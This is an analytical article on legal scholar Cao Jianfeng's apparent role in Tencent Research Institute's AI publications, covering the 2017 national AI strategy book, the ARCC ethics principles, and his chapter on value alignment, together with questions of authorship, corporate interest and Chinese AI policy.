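# Cao Jianfeng's work on Tencent Research Institute's AI books and reports

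## Who is Cao Jianfeng, and how does Tencent Research Institute credit its authors?

Cao Jianfeng (曹建峰), who goes by Jeff Cao in English, is a Chinese legal scholar who works on the law, ethics and governance of artificial intelligence. From 2015 to 2026 he was a research fellow at Tencent Research Institute, which studies law, policy and the social effects of technology within the Chinese company Tencent. In those years the institute published a 2017 book on national AI strategy, several reports on AI ethics, and a 2024 report on the safety and ethics of AI models. Most of these works are credited to organisations rather than people, so the evidence for what Cao contributed comes from contributors' lists, chapter bylines and biographical notes, some of which are much better evidence than others.

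### Career and posts

The fullest recent account of Cao's career is *Jianfeng Cao*, a 2026 profile from the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. According to the profile, Cao has a doctorate in law from the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. He now teaches at Shenzhen University Law School as an associate professor, and he also holds a research fellowship at the university's Institute for Law and Technology. The law school's *成果推介* (2026), a notice of staff publications from May of that year, also lists him as an associate professor. Other profiles still online are out of date. The World Economic Forum's *Jeff Jianfeng Cao* and an event biography from HKU Law, the University of Hong Kong's law faculty, both list him as a senior research fellow at Tencent.

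The older pages show how his interests moved. ChinaFile (2018), an online magazine about China, lists his research fields as AI governance and ethics, self-driving vehicles, legal technology, digital intellectual property and data protection. The World Economic Forum's list adds platform regulation, blockchain and the metaverse. As a lawyer, he follows whatever the internet industry is building. By 2026 the Berggruen Institute puts "AI safety and governance" first, while neither earlier list uses the phrase "AI safety".

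Cao is currently a member of the AI ethics and governance committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, vice-chair of the equivalent committee at the Shenzhen association, and an expert member of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance. The first two bodies are professional associations and the third is a discussion forum, and none of them is a regulator.

The largest claim about Cao's writing also comes from the Berggruen Institute. According to its biographical note, he "has led the planning and writing of over a dozen industry reports" on the development and governance of the internet and AI, and has been principal translator or principal author of several books. Such notes usually rely on information from their subjects, and this one names no titles. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the 2017 book or the 2024 report is included, or which of the books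 Cao wrote and which he translated.

Such notes also give only rough counts of his writing. The Berggruen Institute credits Cao with "dozens of papers and commentaries", while the World Economic Forum, in the older profile, credits him with "hundreds of papers and articles". The larger figure may include short pieces for newspapers and websites, which the Forum mentions alongside journals. The Shenzhen University Law School notice does not resolve the difference, because it covers only one article by Cao and does not list his books or reports.

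### The institute and the company behind it

Tencent Research Institute belongs to Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies. According to Tencent's *About Us*, the company's communication and social services have more than one billion users, and its other businesses include video games, cloud computing, marketing and financial technology. Porchlight Books' *Caict*, a bookseller's page on the institutional editors of the 2017 book, describes the institute as "a public strategy research unit of Tencent" that draws on the company's products, experience and "huge data asset". "Public" here means that the institute studies public policy, not that it is publicly owned.

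The institute's dean, Si Xiao (Jason Si in English), is also a vice president of Tencent. According to his profile at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's law faculty (CUHK Law, *Jason 个人信息*, 2026), Si oversees all of Tencent's industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and frontier technology. He also started the institute's "Tech for Social Good" project, and Tencent now gives the use of technology for good as its guiding principle. The institute's recommendations therefore do not differ much from how the company presents itself.

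The institute's readers are officials, businesses and academics, and the mix varies by publication. Si's commentaries have appeared in two national newspapers, *Guangming Daily* and *Economic Daily*, and in *Study Times*, the paper of the Communist Party's central school for officials. For the 2017 book, the institute worked with the Internet Law Research Center of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. According to the Porchlight Books page, the law center advises government departments on legislation and policy and builds channels between government and companies.

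Other publications are aimed at people who build or buy AI. Tencent Research Institute's *走进“机器外脑”时代* ("Entering the era of the machine external brain", 2024) is a booklet on ten trends in large models. "Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for a large AI model that developers train on broad data and people use for many tasks. The term is broader than "large language model", and the booklet also applies it to systems that make images and systems that control robots. Four of the five organisations behind the booklet are parts of Tencent, and the fifth is Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The booklet ends with comments from investors and company founders.

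The booklet also promotes Tencent's products. In one of its three prefaces, Wu Yunsheng, a vice president of Tencent's cloud business, writes that the company has deployed its large model, Hunyuan, on a trial basis in more than 600 internal services and brought industry-specific models to over 20 sectors. Wu then introduces three new products for corporate customers. Some chapters are promotional too. The one on computing power, for example, recommends Tencent's network technology and says the company's training software is 2.6 times as fast as mainstream frameworks.

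Tencent therefore has a stake in what the institute publishes about AI, because it sells the products under discussion and has to obey the government's rules for them. That doesn't prove any particular finding wrong. People inside the company can see how engineers test and deploy a model, which few outside academics can, and Si writes in another of the prefaces that the ten trends rest partly on Tencent's own work in AI. But when the institute describes Tencent's systems as safe, or advises the state on how strictly to regulate, a reader should look for confirmation from sources without that stake.

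### How the publications name people

Tencent Research Institute often names no individual author. Its English research page lists seven items from April 2020, including "From sexism to hiring inequity, how does AI treat people fairly?", each labelled "TRI-EN" in place of an author's name. The headline of its *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* (2022), which announced a report on explainable AI, presents the report as the work of Tencent as a whole.

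This is institutional authorship, in which an organisation is named as the author and individuals appear only in a contributors' list or not at all. The list, if there is one, is usually ranked. An editorial board or group of advisers comes first. These are senior people whose names lend the work standing, and they may have drafted none of it. Next come the chief editors or lead writers, who plan the work and put it together, and then the contributors, who may each have written a chapter or only a few paragraphs. A name on the list is good evidence that the person took part, but it seldom shows which pages they wrote.

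Biographies add to the confusion. CUHK Law credits Si with having "authored dozens of high-level research reports", while the Berggruen Institute credits Cao with leading over a dozen. Both statements can be true, and the totals may well overlap, since a dean and a research fellow can each list the same report.

The contributors' page of the Tencent Research Institute booklet on ten trends follows this pattern. Under the heading "editorial board" (编委会), it lists advisers, chief editors and planners, a research team and the joint publishers. The first six people appear with their titles. Five of them, including Si, hold senior posts at Tencent or its cloud business, and the sixth is Ma Lizhuang, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The writers, including Cao (曹建峰), follow without titles.

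Unusually, every chapter of this booklet has a byline, so readers can see who wrote each one, not just who is on the list. Seven of the ten chapters have a single author and three have two or more. Cao is the sole author of the tenth, on AI alignment (pages 42 to 44). He wrote about three of the booklet's nearly fifty pages, and nothing in it suggests that he planned the whole, so it is probably not one of the reports that the Berggruen Institute credits him with leading.

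### What Cao wrote under his own name

Cao rarely speaks for himself in an institute publication, but he does in the tenth chapter. It covers value alignment (价值对齐), which means making an AI system's behaviour agree with human intentions and values. In the Tencent Research Institute booklet, he says this matters to him because large models are coming to resemble people and no longer work as purely passive tools. He sees new risks in three areas. People hand decisions to machines, which may discriminate or make things up; they turn to machines for emotional company, which may weaken their ties to one another; and they may use AI and brain–computer interfaces to alter human bodies and minds, which could produce new inequalities.

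He then describes two ways of aligning a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human trainers score the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. In what the American company Anthropic calls constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles and the model grades its own answers against them. Cao calls the first approach bottom-up and the second top-down, and holds that both lead to an assistant that is safe, honest, useful and harmless.

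As evidence that alignment works, Cao writes that GPT-4, after training with human feedback, scored 40% higher than GPT-3.5 on tests of truthfulness and was 82% less likely to respond to requests for prohibited content. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't show how much the feedback contributed. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback, and GPT-4 was a more capable model in other respects.

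The chapter's title presents alignment as an important competitive strength for large-model products and as relevant to the future of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task. The commercial argument suits a Tencent publication, but Cao has continued to stress the importance of alignment since leaving the company. In the *German Law Journal* article that Shenzhen University Law School announced in May 2026, he argues that China should make value alignment a "strategic pillar" of its AI governance. In his view, existing rules mostly act on AI from outside and after the fact, whereas alignment builds the constraints into the system. He proposes that companies include alignment assessments in their filings with regulators, and that China develop technical standards for alignment. Because he has held this view both as a Tencent researcher and as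 a professor, it is more likely to be his own than one his employer gave him.

It is not the institute's settled view either. Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher there, takes nearly the opposite position in a 2026 essay, *Value alignment is a pseudo-concept*. Wang argues that values conflict in ways no common measure can resolve, that "humanity" has no spokesperson who could say what an AI should align with, and that AI systems are already changing the values they are supposed to copy. Wang would replace alignment with open deliberation among everyone affected. The abstract of Cao's journal article also counts moral pluralism and the difficulty of combining many people's values among the obstacles, but Cao treats these as problems to work on, while Wang considers them fatal to alignment. Because the two colleagues could publish such different views under their own names, a signed piece by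 either is poor evidence of the institute's position. Likewise, an unsigned report cannot be taken as Cao's opinion.

Wang also demands that any document claiming to represent human values disclose who drafted it, and would treat one that does not as public relations. Wang is addressing American AI companies and the rules they write for their models, but the same test would be awkward for Tencent's own research institute, which publishes ethical principles without naming their drafters.

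Near the end of the chapter in the Tencent Research Institute booklet, Cao discusses Hunyuan, his employer's own model. He writes that Tencent tests the safety of Hunyuan's responses to prompts, runs exercises in which one team attacks the model and another defends it, and protects its source code and infrastructure. He concludes that the company has built a fairly complete set of safety capabilities. He gave percentages for GPT-4 but gives no test results for Hunyuan, so readers can't tell from the passage how well Tencent's measures work.

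It is also hard to translate, because one Chinese word, *anquan* (安全), covers everything in it. The word means both safety, the absence of unintended harm, and security, protection against attack. Guarding source code is a matter of security. When Cao writes a few lines later about the *anquan* of future general AI, he means safety, and above all whether people can keep such systems under control. A translator has to choose between the two each time, and the choice can make a Chinese text seem more concerned with runaway AI, or with hackers, than it is.

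The same word appears in the title of the institute's 2024 report on large models. Cao refers readers to that report for details of Tencent's safety measures. He credits it to "Tencent Research Institute and other teams" (腾讯研究院等团队) and names no individual author.

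## What does the 2017 book on national AI strategy argue, and what was Cao's part in it?

In November 2017 Tencent Research Institute and three partner organisations published 《人工智能：国家人工智能战略行动抓手》, a wide-ranging book about AI and what China should do with it. The last word of the title, *zhuashou* (抓手), literally means a handle, and Chinese officials use it for a practical means of carrying out a policy. The English title, *Artificial Intelligence: A National Strategic Initiative*, loses that sense. The authors present AI as a contest between countries, and they want China to lead in ethics and regulation as well as in technology. They also warn that old rules can kill new industries. No source assigns any of the chapters to Cao.

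### The editors and the government plan

Palgrave Macmillan's page for Tencent Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists four organisations as editors and no people: the institute, CAICT, Tencent AI Lab (the company's research laboratory, set up in 2016) and Tencent open platform, which gives outside developers access to Tencent's tools and users. Only CAICT is independent of Tencent. The English e-book and hardcover came out in October 2020 and the paperback a year later, although the copyright date is 2021. The book has 32 chapters in 322 pages, so a subject such as privacy gets about ten pages.

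The translation seems to have altered little of the 2017 text, and notes mark where the law had since changed. In the chapter on national strategies, two other notes give a translator's guesses about which sources "the author" had used, which suggests that the translator could not ask.

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, released on 20 July 2017, prompted the book. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published the English version as *Full Translation* (2017). The plan sets targets for three dates, mostly for the size of the industry but also for law and ethics.

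| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan | first ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan | first system of laws, norms and policies, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan | a more comprehensive system of laws, norms and policies |

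The plan also warns that AI could disrupt employment, privacy and social stability, and calls for its development to be kept "safe, reliable, and controllable". *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by MERICS, a German research institute on China, says the plan asks for an ethical framework for people working with machines and codes of conduct for AI developers. An institute that wrote about AI ethics in late 2017 was therefore responding to a government request.

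Work on the book had started before the request came, though. The survey in its first chapter ran in May and June 2017, before the State Council released its plan. This fits a wider point in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a 2018 report by Jeffrey Ding of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Ding argues that local governments and companies were already planning for AI, and that the State Council formalised a priority that many people in China shared.

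### From public opinion to national rivalry

*Artificial Intelligence* has seven parts, and the first five cover technology, industry, strategy, law and ethics. Its opening chapter reports the survey, which drew 2,968 responses through Tencent's questionnaire platform. About two-thirds of the respondents were men, and well over half worked in jobs directly or indirectly related to AI. The authors accept that such a sample cannot represent China as a whole.

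Respondents chose how much of each of nine kinds of work they would hand over to AI. For driving, 41% wanted AI to do most of it under human supervision. For medicine, 49% wanted people to do most of the work with AI's support, and for art and design, 47% wanted people to do it alone. The authors thought the public was too confident that art would remain human work, and they have turned out to be right. They pointed to a pop song that a Sony program had composed in 2016.

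The authors' reading of another result is weaker. Among respondents who called themselves very knowledgeable about AI, 82.63% expected it to be good for society, compared with 59.30% of those who said they understood little. The authors suggest that people who don't understand AI may develop an "ignorant fear" of it. But people who already like a technology tend to read about it, and people who work on it have other reasons to think well of it. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for policy because public education is the remedy if fear comes mostly from ignorance, but regulation may be needed if some of the fear is justified.

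The second part covers the industry sector by sector, from robots and drones to healthcare and investment advice. The chapter on self-driving cars begins with problems city drivers have, such as a poor sense of direction or slow reactions in old age, and argues that the new cars can easily solve them.

In the third part the authors compare national strategies. They say the United States was the first country to make AI a national strategy, through three White House reports, and they liken the American plan to the Apollo moon programme. They believe the United States is seeking the same hegemony in AI that it enjoyed on the internet. They also discuss a British government report on using AI in public administration, the European Union's robotics programme SPARC and Japan's 2015 robot strategy. They conclude that the major powers are racing for a dominant position.

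These documents are too different to support that conclusion. The European and Japanese ones are about robots, and the British one is partly about how the government runs its own offices. Each government may have been doing something more ordinary than competing in a race, even if the documents give that impression when read together. Still, the idea of a race was common in Beijing. The State Council's plan also describes AI as a new focus of international competition, and Ding found that Chinese policymakers used American strategy in particular as a reference point.

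The remaining chapters of this part deal with capital, government, talent and kindness. Tencent Research Institute's *Kind AI* (2021) starts from the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov set out in a 1942 story. A robot may not injure a person or allow one to come to harm; it must obey orders unless they break the first law; and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. *Kind AI* describes the laws as engineering safety measures with ethical standards built in.

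Asimov's laws are of limited use as engineering. They rank duties but don't settle what to do when every available action will hurt someone, and Asimov built many of his stories on the ways they go wrong. The chapter's position, between one on the role of government and one on the fight for talent, is more telling. The book presents safe AI as one of the things a country needs in order to compete.

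### Law and ethics

The law part has six chapters. Judging by their titles, they cover accountability, privacy, hidden unfairness in automated decisions, authorship and, in "Who Am I?", probably the legal status of machines. The last chapter, Tencent Research Institute's *Ten Trends in Artificial Intelligence Law* (2021), ties the part directly to the State Council's plan, which it calls "far-sighted" and treats as a set of signals to lawyers. The government wants research on the legal and ethical problems of AI, followed by laws and norms. It also wants "smart courts" that use AI to collect evidence, analyse cases and read documents, and universities that teach AI alongside another subject, such as law.

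The first of these signals concerns limits on AI. The others concern what AI can do for courts and law schools, and the authors welcome them alongside the first. But a court that relies on software to analyse a case creates a new accountability problem, because a judge may be unable to explain where the analysis went wrong.

The ethics part contains the chapter that later drew foreign attention, a detailed discussion of the Asilomar AI Principles. These are 23 principles for beneficial AI that came out of a conference in California in January 2017. According to Ding, who translated the quotes himself from the Chinese edition, the authors call for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI.

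Those phrases probably don't mean that Tencent wanted strict laws. The chapter's English title begins with the number 23 and the words "strong regulations", which suggests that the regulations are the 23 Asilomar principles. Researchers and entrepreneurs drew up those principles, and nobody has to obey them. The chapter shows that the authors took the dangers of AI seriously enough to explain the principles at length to Chinese readers, but it is poor evidence that they wanted the state to impose anything on companies.

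It is harder to tell how worried they were about very powerful AI. In the first chapter of *Artificial Intelligence* they write that a strong AI system might be far wiser than people and bring unimaginable risks. A few pages earlier they say that artificial general intelligence, if it ever arrives, must come with machine consciousness, which they think is far off. They give no reason for linking the two. A system could be very capable and very dangerous without being conscious, so even if machine consciousness is far off, that is no reason to put off thinking about the risk.

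### A worked case: the car without a driver

Tencent Research Institute's *AI Governance* (2021) argues in chapter 28 that good rules rest on empirical research and match the industry's stage of development. Internet technology changes so fast that many new things fall into a "regulatory vacuum". If officials fill it with old rules, those rules will work badly and are likely to kill innovation.

The book returns several times to self-driving cars, which are a good test of this argument. Suppose a company wants to test a car with nobody at the wheel in a place where traffic law assumes that every car has a driver. Officials can apply the old law, which in effect forbids the test. They can exempt the company from the rules that do not fit; the book discusses an American bill that combined such exemptions with safety standards and cybersecurity requirements. Or officials can write new rules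 for testing, as California did. A note in the English edition mentions the California regulations, which took effect in April 2018.

The book's principle rules out the first course, and the reasoning is sound in this case. A law that requires a human driver keeps driverless cars off the road whether or not they drive better than people, and it does nothing to make them safer.

The principle is much less help in choosing what to do instead. If rules must wait for empirical research, and the research needs cars on the road, the cars will have to come before the rules. California avoided this problem by allowing tests and requiring companies to report on them. The book's chapter on self-driving cars uses data from one of these reports, which Google submits annually to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. An early rule can therefore produce the evidence that later rules need, a possibility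 that the warning about killing innovation leaves out.

It also leaves out the people who might get hurt. Matching regulation to the industry's stage of development protects young companies, but pedestrians need as much protection from a young industry as from an established one, and arguably more.

The book has a chapter on accountability, which includes the question of who pays after an accident. When a person drives carelessly and injures somebody, the victim can claim from the driver. But in a fully automated car, the passenger may have done nothing, the manufacturer may have bought the software from another company, and nobody may be able to identify a particular defect.

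A legislature can deal with this in several ways. It can make the owner pay through compulsory insurance, which gets money to the victim quickly but puts the cost on someone who cannot improve the software. It can make the manufacturer pay regardless of fault, which gives the company best able to prevent accidents a reason to do so but may delay the cars' release. Or it can require the victim to prove a defect, which is very hard to do but keeps the industry's costs low.

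If officials judged these options only by the danger to innovation, they would lean towards the last because it burdens companies least, though few people would call that fair. The governance chapter's principle is a reasonable objection to outdated rules, but officials can't use it to decide how to divide the losses from a new technology, which is largely the purpose of liability law.

Supervised driving, which 41% of the survey's respondents preferred, makes responsibility even harder to divide. The human supervisor is the obvious person to blame, but is unlikely to be ready for a failure after watching the car drive itself safely for months.

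### Cao's part

Cao also writes about liability for AI. In a later article under his own name, *Who is responsible for AI accidents*, he calls responsibility for accidents "the core issue in the AI era". He was at the institute when the book came out, and he also works on self-driving vehicles and digital intellectual property, so he may have written the chapters on accountability and authorship.

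The guess may be right, but nothing confirms it. The English edition credits every chapter, including the legal ones, to the same four organisations. Library records don't help either. Texas A&M University's entry for *Artificial intelligence* (2021) lists ProQuest, an e-book distributor, as the corporate author. Ding identifies the authors only as Tencent researchers and CAICT academics.

Cao's fields of research are weak evidence too, because other people involved shared them. CAICT's contribution came from its Internet Law Research Center, and the institute employed other researchers who wrote about law. For now, no chapter or argument in the book can safely be attributed to Cao, though a contributors' list in the Chinese edition could at least show whether he took part.

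### How readers used the book

Neither edition seems to have received an academic review. The most substantial outside response is Ding's March 2018 report, which appeared four months after the Chinese edition and made a small part of it available to English readers.

Ding cited the book to challenge what he called the myth that there was "little to no discussion" of AI ethics and safety in China. His main evidence was the Asilomar chapter. He also translated a passage from another chapter, in which the authors write that China should construct guidelines for AI ethics and "go from being a follower to being a leader" in areas such as legislation and regulation. Ding took this to mean that they saw ethics and safety as a way for China to gain a strategic advantage.

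He added an account of the book's launch, at a seminar that CAICT hosted in November 2017. Representatives of the Supreme People's Court and Si Xiao, dean of Tencent Research Institute, attended. At the seminar, Shen Weixing, dean of Tsinghua University's law school, said people should embrace AI without worrying too much, but Li Guobin, who headed a research institute for communication law in Beijing, wanted scholars to deal with the legal problems before they arose.

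Ding claimed only that discussion of AI safety in China was "emerging". His figures show how little contact Chinese institutions had with foreign work on the subject. Of more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference, one worked at a Chinese institution. Of 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter for a ban on autonomous weapons, three did, all in Hong Kong. One book is enough to refute the claim that nobody in China discussed AI safety, but not to show that many people did.

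A year later Gregory Allen covered some of the same ground in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Allen does not cite the book, though he cites Ding for the open letter, as limited evidence that Chinese researchers worried less about autonomous weapons than Western ones. His evidence of concern in China comes from officials he met and from a 2018 white paper in which CAICT, the book's co-editor, urged the government to avoid AI arms races.

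Palgrave Macmillan sold the English edition, Tencent Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), as a guide to the Chinese state. On its page for the book, the publisher promises an explanation of how the government plans to use AI for "controversial initiatives". The German bookseller Lehmanns lists the book under the keywords "Social Credit System" and "Surveillance". Western readers associated both subjects with Chinese AI in 2020, but neither appears in the titles of the first 23 chapters, whose topics include smart homes and investment advice.

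One objection to Ding's use of the book is that a company may write about ethics to look responsible. Tencent had good reason to do so, because the government had just asked for ethical norms and a company that helped draft them could hope to influence them. In 2018, according to CNAS, the government named Tencent one of its "AI Champions". Executives at SenseTime, another company on the list, told Allen that the status brought a privileged position in setting technical standards. The book's contents are consistent with this motive, since it praises voluntary principles and warns against heavy regulation.

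The objection weakens Ding's claim less than it may seem to, because he was arguing that a discussion existed, and people can have a discussion for self-interested reasons. The book also introduced Chinese readers to the Asilomar principles, whatever Tencent hoped to gain from it, and CAICT's involvement means the text was never purely a company's. Tencent's motive matters more for predicting how it would behave when safety became expensive. The book is weak evidence for that, because very little in it would have cost the company anything. Tencent did later adopt its own ethical guidelines, four principles that Tencent Research Institute calls ARCC.

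## What ethical rules for AI did the institute propose after the book?

Pony Ma, Tencent's chairman and chief executive, said that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Si Xiao translated these four requirements into English as ARCC and expanded each into a list of duties. MERICS dates the principles to 2018. The institute names only Ma and Si, and no source credits Cao with any of the text.

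### The four principles

Si chose the acronym because it sounds like "ark". In Tencent Research Institute's English text, he argues that AI needs an "ethical ark" to develop healthily, just as human civilisation needed Noah's Ark to survive. Some of the duties that follow are specific enough to check, but others are very broad.

To make AI "available", developers should spread its benefits widely, respect human dignity and cultural diversity, and treat people fairly. For fairness, they need accurate, current and representative data, and they should look for bias and remove it. Si suggests audits, impact assessments and ethics boards as possible ways to do this.

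To make AI reliable, developers should test it rigorously, defend it against cyberattacks and design it to protect privacy. Si also lists "political security", a term the Communist Party uses for protecting its own rule. *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), a set of English slides from Tencent Research Institute, lists "social" security instead. The institute gives no reason for the change and may only have wanted to sound better to foreigners.

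The principle of control requires people to keep effective command of AI and to limit where they use it. The 2020 slides add that humans take responsibility for AI. Both versions say that benefits should substantially outweigh the "controllable risks". This wording leaves out risks nobody can control, where limits would matter most.

Si also applies the "precautionary principle" to artificial general intelligence and to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In law, this principle usually allows officials to act against a serious danger before scientists have proved that it exists, so it could justify delaying a powerful system that nobody has shown to be harmful. But Si says only that such AI must serve the interests of humanity, and doesn't say who could order a delay or on what evidence. The heading in the slides is the softer "precautionary measures".

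Even so, ARCC takes general AI more seriously than the 2017 book did. The book treated machine consciousness as a precondition for general AI. Si doesn't set that condition and asks people to prepare for general AI as something that "may appear in the future".

The 2020 slides present ARCC as part of a wider programme to rebuild trust in digital society, which also covers people's wellbeing online and the use of technology for social good. They also call for "value-aligned" AI, which here mostly means designing products with fairness, privacy and users' rights in mind. One of the methods listed is federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Cao later used "value-aligned" in a narrower sense for large models.

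### Explaining decisions without publishing the code

Many AI models are "black boxes", meaning even their developers can't easily say why a particular input led to a particular result. Si would rather a company explain its decisions than publish its technology. According to the 2020 slides, the company need not disclose the complete algorithm or every step the system took. How much it discloses should depend on who is asking, and the company may take intellectual property into account.

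This is sensible where customers are concerned. Few of them could read the code, and the code of a machine-learning system reveals little because most of the system's behaviour comes from numbers learned in training. Publishing the code could also help people cheat the system.

The company chooses what to explain, so it can give a true reason and leave out a more important one, and nobody without access to the model will know. Si's proposal for audits would help if auditors could see more than customers do. But a company could cite its intellectual property to withhold information from auditors too, and Si doesn't say who would settle the dispute.

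How easily a result can be explained also depends on the type of model. In *算法透明层次论*, an article on levels of algorithmic transparency, An Jincheng (2023) distinguishes models that are transparent in themselves from those that need an explanation afterwards. If a bank adds up points for income and past repayments, the points explain the result. With a neural network, the bank usually needs a second method to estimate what influenced the result, and that estimate can be wrong. ARCC has no rule that companies should choose the simpler model when a decision greatly affects someone.

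The institute returned to the subject in January 2022 with a report on explainable AI. The headline on its website describes the report as the first in China, with both ideas and practical methods for opening the black box. Cao's part in it is unclear. In March he moderated a round table on explainable AI, its legal requirements and its connection with fairness, at an event organised by the institute and Tencent AI Lab, according to the programme published by 机器之心 (2022), a Chinese AI news site. He clearly knew the subject, but this doesn't show that he wrote the report. Wu Bingzhe of the lab and Wang Huanchao, the colleague who later called value alignment a pseudo-concept, presented Tencent's own work on trustworthy AI.

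### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses software that rejects a market stallholder's loan application. To meet the fairness duties under "available", the bank should check whether its data represent people like her. If most of its past borrowers had monthly salaries, the model may give applicants with irregular incomes lower scores, even though stallholders repay just as often.

The bank should also have tested the model on such applicants before using it, and it must keep her financial records safe. For the system to be comprehensible, the bank has to tell her that it uses AI, explain the refusal and let her challenge it. For it to be controllable, someone at the bank must be accountable for the decision and able to overturn it.

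An explanation would probably help her more than the source code. If the bank says her records cover too short a period, she can apply again later. But the same explanation could be accurate even if the bank refused women twice as often as men with similar finances. To discover that, somebody would have to compare thousands of decisions, which no single applicant can do.

The comparison brings two of the principles into conflict. Suppose the woman belongs to an ethnic minority, and the bank wants to know whether its model treats minority applicants unfairly. The bank needs to record applicants' ethnicity, or at least estimate it. Otherwise it may miss the bias, because a model can pick up ethnicity indirectly from an address or a name. But the privacy duties under "reliable" are a reason not to collect sensitive information that the bank doesn't need for the loan itself. Employees could misuse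 the record, or hackers could steal it.

An independent auditor could hold the sensitive records separately and report only the overall results. That would reduce the conflict, but the bank would still have to decide how much privacy to give up for a better test of fairness. ARCC does not rank the principles, unlike Asimov's laws of robotics, which set an order of priority despite their faults.

Chinese law now covers part of this case. An notes that Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law entitles people to an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on their interests, but considers the provision too general because it leaves key questions unanswered. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) also warn in *数字金融场景中人工智能模型可解释性风险的特征与治理研究*, a study of AI in digital finance, that explanations can stop working when developers update a model. After such an update, the reason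 the bank gave the stallholder in March may no longer apply when she returns in June.

### Cao's own view in 2018

Cao gave his own opinion in July 2018, in ChinaFile's *China May Become the World's Leader in AI*, a written discussion among five contributors. He argued that data and algorithms would come to drive the machines the world relies on, creating what he called an "algorithmic society". Because algorithms may be very hard for people to understand, he wrote, such a society carries risks and needs both legal and ethical rules. He added that European countries had already begun to make such rules.

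Si's principles are based on much the same worry about systems people cannot understand. But Cao also counted "relatively loose Internet regulation" among China's advantages, along with government support and a huge market that supplied companies with data. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, likewise describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of minimal regulation in China.

Cao's two positions are compatible if he wanted narrow rules against misuse and freedom for everything else. That was roughly the 2017 book's position too. But he didn't say what should happen when a rule against misuse also slows down a useful product, and in that case his two positions would conflict.

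He was more definite about China's weaknesses, writing that it still lagged "far behind America", especially in chips, core algorithms and top researchers. His example was ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had nearly collapsed that year after the United States cut it off from its American suppliers. He wanted China to spend more on basic research and training people.

The discussion's full title includes the question of "at what cost" China might lead in AI, but Cao said little about that. Another contributor to the ChinaFile conversation, Lotus Ruan, noted that Tencent's messaging app WeChat had worked with Guangdong province on a digital identity card, and that users had been arrested for mocking state leaders. Cao mentioned neither privacy nor surveillance. As a Tencent employee, he had obvious reasons to avoid both, so his silence reveals little about what he thought. ARCC goes further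 than his comment and lists privacy and freedom of expression among the rights that AI should respect.

### Who has to follow the principles?

Tencent's principles were voluntary and not binding. MERICS called them the most detailed that any Chinese company had produced by 2021, but found that few companies had turned such commitments into procedures. It could not tell whether the principles changed how companies developed AI or only improved their reputations. A 2019 survey of several countries by Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, found no apparent internal ethics board at Tencent.

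Daly and colleagues also offer a reason why such documents often achieve little. Ethics developed close to the work can change what an organisation does, but it has to be narrow and pragmatic. More radical demands need some distance from the organisation, and usually have hardly any effect. ARCC came from inside Tencent, yet much of it is as broad as a declaration from outside. Engineers can do little with its instruction to serve the interests of humanity, though they can act on its advice about representative data.

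Si anticipates the objection that Tencent wanted ethics in place of law. Si writes that "ethics is just the beginning" and proposes rules ranging from social conventions and self-regulation to technical standards, government regulations, criminal law and international law. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't help people whom AI systems harm before the relevant laws exist. Si also doesn't say which problems need which kind of rule.

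Ma, who was a deputy in China's national legislature as well as Tencent's chief executive, did ask the government to act. In March 2019 he submitted proposals to the legislature on the ethics of technology. According to 环球网 (2019), a Chinese news site, he wanted national ethical guidelines, safety standards for AI applications and a common global framework. He also wanted regulators to draft the guidelines with companies, academics and the public, and to support self-regulation by industry. Tencent would have accepted some rules but gained a say in drafting them.

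*China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) explains how Chinese policy on AI ethics develops through a community of practice, a group of people who learn from one another by working on the same problems. It identifies a fairly stable group drawn from government, universities and private companies, and finds that government actors cultivate and lead it. On this account, companies such as Tencent help shape policy as members of the group.

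The history of ARCC is consistent with that. The State Council asked for ethical norms in 2017, Tencent published its principles the next year, and Ma then took his proposals to the legislature. But this sequence doesn't show that any official used ARCC.

Companies seem to have more influence over technical details. *China's approach to AI standardisation* (2024), from the Finnish research institute FIIA, describes AI standard-setting as led by companies and guided by the state. Xuechen Chen, who co-wrote a paper covered by Northeastern Global News (2026), argues that commercial interests and traditional values also shape Chinese AI governance. She finds that companies restrain their own systems partly to keep customers. Even a voluntary rule may therefore have some force when breaking it would reduce sales.

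In a talk on the same research, *A community-of-practice approach to understanding Chinese policymaking on AI ethics*, Qiao-Franco (2023) says that principles such as privacy and fairness resemble Western ones but carry different connotations in China. ARCC mentions freedom of expression, for instance, but the company behind it has to obey Chinese censorship law.

Some of what Si suggested has since become compulsory. He listed ethics boards as one possible mechanism, and the 2020 slides replaced them with the vaguer "ethical review". China's industry ministry and other agencies later drafted a regulation that requires organisations developing AI to set up an ethics review committee or pay for an outside one. China released the final trial version in April 2026, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, an English translation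 by a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET says the draft requires the committees to check that AI does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee could therefore satisfy the state without helping someone who was refused a loan.

### Tencent's current principles

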